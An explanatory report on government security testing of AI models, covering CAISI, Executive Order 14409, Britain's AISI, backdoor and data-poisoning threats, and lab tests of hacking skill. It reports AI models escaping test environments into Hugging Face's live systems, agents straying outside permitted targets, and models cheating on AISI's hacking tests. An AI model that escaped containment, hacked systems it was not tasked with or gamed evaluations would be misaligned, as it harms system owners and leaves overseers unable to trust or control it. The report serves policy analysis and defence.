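# AI-enabled hacking and foreign interference as grounds for government security checks of new AI models

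## What governments check new AI models for

Governments test new AI models to find out whether they could endanger national security, either before public release (a pre-release check) or soon after. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers take part voluntarily, at least officially.

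Both governments began this work in 2023, but for a while the US seemed more likely to cut back its part than expand it. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Then in April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Soon afterwards the news site Axios reported, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was meeting companies and trade groups about a security framework for AI. One of Axios's two sources said the plan was older than Mythos, so the model may have sped up a policy change that was already under way.

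### Models, weights and safeguards

AI models are programs built around a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out close to random. The developer has the program predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the predictions slightly better. Later rounds of training turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, developers and governments have to test a new model to learn whether it can, for example, find flaws in a web browser. Many models also work as agents, which means the developer connects them to tools such as a browser or a command line and they carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one.

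A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability when it comes out. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", since a frontier model is ordinary a year later. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead and counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others building such models.

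Without safeguards, a capable model will help with a crime as readily as with a harmless task. Developers therefore train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. How well these safeguards hold after release depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them, ban the account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. A user with modest skill can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

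Because of that difference, a government that finds a problem in a closed model a month after release can still get it fixed, but testing an open-weight model can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

### Four threats

Hacking and foreign interference are both national security concerns, but together they cover four separate threats, and a test that detects one can easily miss the others.

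People may use AI models as tools for hacking. A criminal or a state's hacker might have a model search software for a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use, or write an exploit, which is the code or method that uses the flaw to gain access. Testers want to know the uplift, meaning how much better the attacker does with the model than with the tools already available. The usual tests have the model look for known flaws or attack a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practice.

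An AI agent given a legitimate task may also hack into a system that nobody told it to touch. This takes the same skills as hacking on request, so a test of those skills will show whether an agent could do it. To learn whether the agent would do it, testers have to watch how it behaves in realistic situations, preferably in an environment it can't escape.

Foreign influence campaigns are covert, organised efforts by a state or its agents to shift opinion in another country. A model can write the posts, translate them and maintain many fake personas to publish them. An American model works as well for this as a Chinese one. These uses rely on fluent, persuasive writing, which is awkward to treat as a dangerous capability because developers also sell it to everybody.

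The remaining threat is interference carried by the model itself and aimed at its users. A model may have a foreign slant, for instance by repeating a government's line on disputed territory. Someone may also have tampered with it, for instance by installing a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which is a word or situation that makes the model behave differently from usual. One way to do this is data poisoning, in which somebody plants material in the training data. Testers can look for slant fairly easily by asking obvious questions and reading the answers, but a hidden trigger is much harder to find because they don't know which word or situation to try.

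### CAISI's mandate and its agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation in the name of national security. Under the mandate, CAISI is to help write voluntary standards, be industry's main contact in government, and test models, but the mandate gives it no power to license or forbid anything.

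CAISI tests for risks that arise from a model's capabilities and from its country of origin. It is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Hacking is a concern with any capable model. Concerns about influence and tampering apply to models from particular countries, so CAISI is also to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", including possible backdoors and other covert behaviour. It also compares the abilities of American and adversary systems and tracks how widely people adopt foreign ones.

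In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the body has since changed its name again. It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists the same duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The old name, CAISI, is still more familiar.

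Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in 2024. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that they gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did nothing to make the results public and left out other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's mandate and the president's AI action plan. The agreements then covered five developers, all American, but not Meta.

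Under the May agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release and do related research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may provide versions with "reduced or removed safeguards". This is sensible because safeguards sometimes fail, and testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to attempt one. The drawback is that a government office then holds, or can access, a more dangerous version of the model than any customer will get.

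### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the tasks in the order concern defending computer networks, and only one of its five sections, section 3, deals with checks of models.

The purpose statement in Section 1 praises the AI industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced AI also brings new national security considerations.

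Section 2 concerns defence. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritise protecting national security, military and civilian federal systems, and widen access to defensive tools for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse, with industry taking part voluntarily, to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for records of the programme, objects that the White House did not name the companies taking part or disclose the terms. The rest of section 2 covers grants and hiring.

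Under section 3(a), the centre of the checking regime, the agencies must build "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for network defence. NIST, and with it CAISI, has only a consulting role. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only hacking ability, and section 3(a) does not mention biology, persuasion or foreign control.

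Under Section 3(b), the same agencies had to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before public release, although news accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before everyone else gets it. It also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what should happen if reviewers dislike what they find. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the purpose as an "early look" at powerful models, and based on the text alone, the framework provides little more than that.

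Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A commentary in the law journal Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and Congress has passed none. The Center for American Progress considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Its main evidence is that ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

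Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Section 5 includes the standard provision that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer unhappy with a review cannot sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service found gaps in the programme's design within weeks. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find what matters. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives hackers a new target.

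### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people whom officials briefed, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop*. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This differs from the order, which describes a threshold of hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The framework's looser wording about "national security risks" could in principle let reviewers look at more than hacking, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

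The framework excludes open models, stating that it places no restrictions on them once their makers have released them. For closed models, Axios reported several working rules. Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, so no single office is solely responsible for the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. An early version may behave differently from the one people will use, but submitting late leaves less time to change anything. Companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the scheme.

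Some reviews started before the framework existed. Fortune (2026) reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model the same month.

The text has not been published since. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The government soon released a first batch of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, counted as 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Then, on 30 October, the government sent a letter refusing to release any of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's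 *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The index attached to that letter lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. It also lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government was therefore choosing partners more than a month before it finished the framework for choosing them.

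In August an unnamed White House official described the framework as unclassified but said that was no reason to broadcast it, according to press reports quoted by Protect Democracy. But in October the government withheld the same seven pages partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which applies to properly classified material. Someone may have classified part of the document in between, or the official may have been speaking loosely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

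### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI does comparable work and is more public about it. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. It tests leading models, most of them American, under agreements with their developers, in some cases before release. At first it had no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Its staff measure models' chemical and biological knowledge and their hacking ability, including whether they can carry out complete attacks on cyber ranges. They also try to break developers' safeguards and study whether models act on their own in ways nobody intended. They have run experiments on how far a conversation with a model can shift someone's political views, which neither CAISI's mandate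 nor the American order mentions. AISI publishes much of its work, while the American benchmark is classified, so people without a clearance can often learn more about what government testers see from AISI's results.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised: internal monitoring of each model's capabilities and conduct, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing them all. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. That clause followed a series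 of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that test models had escaped their test environments. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The government does no testing under it, but according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Congress has not passed a law on such checks. In July the Congressional Research Service cited one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a discussion draft on security testing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, names two more bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and considers both early attempts to address some of the issues. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly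 a congressional override.

### Which instrument addresses which threat

The table sets the American instruments against the four threats, going by their published terms or, for the framework, by press accounts of them.

| Instrument | People hacking with AI | Agents hacking unasked | Foreign influence campaigns | Foreign slant or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with US developers | Yes, before and after release | Not named | Not named | Not named |
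| CAISI's work on adversaries' models | Yes, when it measures their abilities | Not named | At most, campaigns that use such models | Yes, usually after release |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Yes; the benchmark measures this | Measures ability, not conduct | No | No |
| August 2026 framework | Yes, for closed models | Unknown | Unknown | Leaves out open models, including the leading Chinese ones |
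| September 2026 accord | Yes, through companies' own controls | Yes, explicitly | No | No |

The framework deals mostly with hacking by people, but even there it doesn't cover American companies that publish the weights of strong hacking models. Checks after release are least effective for models with open weights.

Influence campaigns are the threat these documents cover least clearly. CAISI's mandate includes "malign foreign influence", but only where it arises from the use of adversaries' systems. That probably means cases such as an American asking a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan and getting Beijing's answer. A Russian team using an American model to write fake posts is a different problem, and none of these documents clearly makes anyone responsible for testing for it before a model's release.

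CAISI is responsible for checking models for foreign slant and tampering, but it generally examines Chinese models after their release, because none of the five developers with testing agreements in May 2026 was Chinese. The developer Z.ai, for example, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists CAISI's assessment of it among the centre's news. Such a test can warn buyers and government departments, but it doesn't affect whether the model is released.

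The August framework changes none of this. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with Washington. For those models, the administration has considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It has also considered using the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Officials also discussed a public advisory against using Chinese models. In August 2026 Axios described the question as "far from resolved".

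## How the feared harms would come about

When a model breaks into a simulated network, testers learn that one condition for a real attack holds. Other conditions must also hold before anyone is harmed, and they differ for each of the four threats.

### The conditions for each kind of harm

For an AI-enabled hack to succeed, someone with a motive to break in must have access to a capable model, whether as an ordinary customer, by getting round the developer's safeguards or by downloading open weights. The model must make them significantly more capable than they would be without it. It must help them exploit a weakness in their target, and the target's defence must fail, for example because nobody installed the software maker's fix in time.

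An attack succeeds only if all five conditions hold, so its chance of success is the product of each condition's chance, given the ones before it. If each had an even chance, about 3% of attempts would succeed, or about 30 in every thousand. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents can therefore be effective attackers without being expert hackers. An agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and a criminal needs only a few successes to make money.

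An AI agent could hack a system without anyone wanting it to. For this to happen, the agent must stray from its task, have the skill to break in, find a way out of the environment where its operators put it, and have a vulnerable system within reach. Its operators must also fail to stop it in time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) emphasizes the way out most. In July 2026, OpenAI models running in a test environment reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and then failed to isolate them properly. That seems fair, but an agent that reliably kept to its task would have done no damage even in a poorly isolated environment.

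A foreign influence campaign has to reach real people in the target country, so its accounts must avoid being removed by the platforms and find an audience. Its material must then change what some of those people think, and the change must last long enough, among enough of the right people, to affect a vote or a policy. A hypothetical campaign that reaches a million voters and switches one in a thousand changes a thousand votes, which is enough to decide a very close race but few others. If a campaign's main difficulty is finding an audience, AI's help with the writing may add little.

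Tampering requires the most steps to cause harm. Someone has to plant a change in the training data or the model itself, and the change must survive any later training, which may overwrite it. An organisation must then deploy the model somewhere sensitive, because a hidden trigger matters much more in an agent that writes software for a ministry than in one that suggests recipes. Finally, the trigger has to occur, and whoever checks the model's work has to miss the result. The planting step looks feasible. Woodward and Rogoyski describe growing evidence of attackers placing malicious code in public software repositories, where AI agents pick it up and spread it, and where it could end up in the training data of later models.

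A foreign slant in a model's answers can influence anyone who asks about the subject and believes the answer. It needs neither a trigger nor a sensitive deployment, so it is much more likely than a backdoor to have some effect, though each case does less damage.

### Why skill alone doesn't give a likelihood

Risk assessors usually identify a hazard, then estimate its frequency and consequences. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that testing a model's hacking skill identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which is more likely if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection.

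AI models can gain a skill that is useful to criminals without causing a surge in crime. One example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from its release in November 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no surge in recorded phishing afterwards. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains mattered that much, writing the emails probably wasn't what held phishers back. The two researchers acknowledge that slow adoption of AI could also explain the figures. Their example also dates from early 2025, and the ability to find zero-days is much rarer than the ability to write good prose.

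Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a related objection in *The LLM Mirage* to rules that judge a model by the computing power used to train it, arguing that the danger depends on capability, intent and the context of deployment. The NSA's benchmark is a better test of capability than a computing threshold because it measures an ability directly, but it doesn't cover intent or the context of deployment.

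### Uplift compared with what?

The case for restricting a model rests on the harm it would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this "marginal risk", the additional risk relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. An analyst first names the threat and the attacker, then establishes how much of the harm already occurs and how well existing defences deal with it, and only then asks what the model adds. The analyst must also consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. The paper applied this method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk from open models to be low, partly because hackers already had free tools for such searches. The method still works, although that judgement is well out of date.

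*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) divides the uplift AI gives attackers into three kinds. A model may make each attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or bring larger and better defended targets within reach. Tests of a model's skill are mainly informative about attackers' success and choice of target. They are less informative about the number of attacks, which depends on price, speed and how many people attempt them.

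An experiment in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much AI can help people hack. The researchers paired 40 people by experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model, while the other could use no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network with an outer zone and protected internal systems. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 got into the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

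The researchers also ran the agent by itself. It found 22 weaknesses, far more than the average person working without AI, but never got into the internal network. A test of the model alone would therefore have understated what people could do with it. The highest individual score, however, went to someone working without AI. The trial also has some bearing on hacking that nobody ordered, since 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with 2 of those without.

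The trial, though, uses the wrong baseline for a government deciding whether to restrict a new model. A hacker who can't get the newest model will use the best one still available, so the relevant comparison is between those two. The gap may be small. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, has pointed to research in which cheap open-weight models found many of the same flaws that Claude Mythos had found. The ASD no longer considers it safe to assume that attackers are many months behind the frontier. The research probably overstates how close the cheap models are, because finding a flaw again is easier when the researcher knows roughly where to look. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a joint British and American assessment of the open-weight Kimi K3, describe the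 gap in hacking ability as real but narrowing.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

A defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos, and concludes that defenders can now win. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of skilled work finding one that the defenders missed. But "the defects are finite," Mozilla writes, so if a machine can cheaply find every flaw that a skilled person could, the defender can get to all of them first. Mozilla cautions that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws could multiply as fast as anyone finds them. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*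 (2026) accepts Mozilla's conclusion, provided that defenders can make patches and get them to users quickly.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens if they can't. Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, λ the share of them that people find each month without AI, and k the factor by which AI speeds this up. If a fraction θ of the finds need fixing and the staff can fix μ a month, the backlog grows whenever

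θ × k × λ × U > μ.

In an invented example, a system has 1,000 hidden flaws that all need fixing, and people find 1% of those still hidden each month. A team that can fix 20 a month can easily handle the 10 found in the first month. If AI triples the rate of discovery, people find 30 that month and the team falls behind. Discoveries slow down as the hidden flaws run out, so Mozilla's optimism would be justified if nobody wrote new code, but in practice updates keep adding flaws. In the long run, the team catches up only if updates add fewer flaws that need fixing each month than it can fix.

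A growing backlog matters more when attackers also have AI. An organisation is exposed from the time a working exploit exists until it installs the patch, and AI can help attackers produce the exploit sooner. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also concludes, from a different model, that the outcome depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits then grows without limit. The two models disagree about which part of defence will be the bottleneck, and settling the question would require real data.

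Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in vulnerabilities discovered by AI. Some equipment can't receive patches because its maker no longer supports it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to replace such equipment or bring it back into support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*.

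Zhuo and colleagues also expect AI to make these systems worth attacking. A skilled hacker wouldn't spend weeks on a small organisation's obscure software, but an agent that costs little to run might. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore expect that well-funded defenders may gain from AI, while poorly funded bodies with old systems will face stronger attackers and be unable to use the new defences.

The most useful direct evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to its Mythos model for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported vulnerabilities as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers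 exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, since the number of exploited flaws didn't change and the share fell largely because the total grew. The study does show that publishing many more flaws gave attackers no visible help, though it was reasonable to fear that it would. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. The defenders also had a better model than almost anyone attacking them at the time, so the results may not hold once attackers catch up.

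Contests are closer when attackers and defenders both use AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 such contests, in which defending agents patched 54% of the vulnerabilities and attacking agents gained initial access through 28%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, left open which side would benefit more. Evidence since then suggests that big software makers with early access benefit more than attackers, but it gives much less reason for confidence about the organisations that have to install what they produce.

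### A worked example with invented numbers

Murray and colleagues calculate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm done. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the harm, counting only break-ins.

Suppose 100 hacking groups each make 10 attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed. That gives 20 break-ins. If AI lets each group make 30 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total is 90. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, since tripling them at the old success rate would give 60. If defenders also use AI and the success rate falls to 1%, the total is 30, which is still more than the original 20 even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

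Suppose a government check detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, and detection leads to an effective restriction in half of those cases. The restriction stops only attackers who have no good substitute for the model, say 40%. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 by 0.4 gives 0.16, so the check prevents 16% of the break-ins that AI would have added. If AI raises the total from 20 to 90, that is about 11 of the additional 70. The calculation excludes the original 20 because those attacks never depended on AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the same approach to setting limits on models, estimating first the harm that would occur without AI and then the harm that AI adds.

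Improving the restrictions would prevent more break-ins than improving the test. With everything else the same, a perfect test would prevent 14 break-ins instead of 11, while the check would prevent about 22 if every detection led to an effective restriction. If a comparable open-weight model came out, so that only 10% of attackers lacked a substitute, the check would prevent only about 3. A restriction on a closed model therefore becomes less useful as comparable open-weight models come out, and its main benefit may be the time it gives defenders to prepare.

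That head start disappears if the restriction keeps the model from defenders too. In the case where defenders use AI and the total is 30, AI has added only 10 break-ins, and the check prevents fewer than 2 of them. If the same restriction weakened defences enough to raise the success rate from 1% to 1.1%, it would add 3 break-ins, more than the check prevents. This is a reason to let "trusted partners" have a model early, as Executive Order 14409 provides, although the benefit depends on who the partners are.

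The calculation treats all break-ins as equally bad, which is a serious simplification. The attackers with no substitute are probably the less capable ones, since a state's hackers can run open models on their own machines or develop private tools. So a check might prevent 16% of the added break-ins but less than 16% of the added harm. The calculation also leaves out the downsides of restricting models that turn out to be harmless.

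### What each kind of evidence can tell us

Testers have three main ways to study misuse before a model's release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that automated tests are broad and easy to repeat but reproduce little of the trial and error in a real attack. Experts who play the attacker reproduce more of it, but the results depend on which experts take part and what resources they have. Uplift trials measure what a person and a model can do together, but the results could change with different participants, tasks or time limits.

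All three require specifying the attacker, because a model that greatly improves a novice's chances of success may not improve an intelligence agency's at all. Zhang looked at the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that five, including Anthropic's and Nvidia's, did not describe what kind of attacker would do the hacking. Magic, a smaller developer, was unusually specific. It described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell what kind of attacker it is based on.

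Records of real attacks provide information that laboratory tests can't, such as who has a motive and which defences fail. But the International AI Safety Report warns that a rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders have become better at detecting them. Investigators also often can't tell whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI.

| Kind of evidence | Conditions it can inform | Conditions it leaves open |
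|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of hacking | Whether the model has the skill | Motive, adoption, real defences |
| Uplift trials | How much a particular attacker gains | How many attackers will use the model, and how often |
| Tests of agents' conduct | Whether an agent goes beyond its task | How well real operators contain it |
| Attack records and incident reports | Motive, adoption, targets, failed defences | Undetected attacks; what AI contributed |
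| Persuasion experiments | Whether a message changes opinions | Reach, and effects on votes or policy |
| Tests for political slant | Whether the answers follow a government's line | Whether users believe them |
| Tampering experiments | Whether a planted change survives training and responds to its trigger | Whether anyone has planted one, and where people deploy the model |

Experts can forecast any of these conditions, even those nobody has data on, but their forecasts rest on judgement. Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists to estimate AI's effect on one type of attack. The estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success.

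## Laboratory tests of how well AI models hack

AISI and CAISI measure a model's hacking skill mainly with puzzles, exploit-writing tasks and simulated networks. A few researchers also compare people working with and without AI. Scores have risen so quickly since April 2026 that the best models now get full or nearly full marks on several tests that recently looked hard.

### Puzzles, exploits, networks and people

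The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from contests for security specialists. The tester hides a short text, the "flag", in a flawed program or server, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read the flag. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, someone with a technical background and little security experience can usually solve the easiest, while the hardest require at least ten years' experience. Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but each tests a single skill and always contains a usable flaw, while a real target may not have one.

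In exploit-writing benchmarks, the tester describes a known vulnerability and the model has to write code that uses it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. It gives credit for progress through 16 stages, the last of which is "arbitrary code execution", when the attacker can run any code they like. A model can therefore score 30% without writing one exploit that takes control. Even the last stage doesn't give control of the whole computer. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the code runs inside the browser's sandbox, a sealed-off area, and an attacker would normally need another flaw to get out of it.

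These benchmarks do not test whether a model can find the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for public benchmarks of that skill and found none on which the best models still had room to improve.

Cyber ranges are the tests that come closest to a real attack. The model gets a goal and usually a foothold on a simulated network. It then has to complete a sequence of dozens of steps across many computers, recovering when something fails. A good range can take months to build, so AISI has only a few, and a model that succeeds on one network may not succeed on another.

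Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. In the trial by Yu and colleagues described earlier, many more people reached the internal network with AI than without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand, so the effect is almost certainly real, at least for that network and model.

Such trials are rare, probably because they are slow and a better model may come out before the researchers have finished. Some testers use puzzles instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes "uplift", where AI assists a human attacker, from "autonomy", where AI carries out the whole attack. But it estimates uplift by having models solve puzzles alone. Yu and colleagues' results for the agent working alone suggest that this is a weak substitute.

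All these scores depend on how much work the tester lets the model do. Testers count this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising the limit changes a model's measured ability, and even how fast the frontier seems to move. The number of tries matters too. AISI usually reports the average success rate per try, while OpenAI has counted how often a model solves a puzzle at least once in 12 tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

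1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single try would score 93% if it had 12 tries and needed only one success. Comparing two developers' scores without checking how many tries each allowed can therefore be seriously misleading.

Cheating can also distort results. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A milder version affects CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to crash a program through one particular old flaw. The instructions don't make this restriction very clear, and when models are allowed to use any flaw they find, the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time. Crashes through other flaws make the test unreliable as a measure of a specific skill, even though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

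### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model succeeded on expert puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

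Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the control equipment.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

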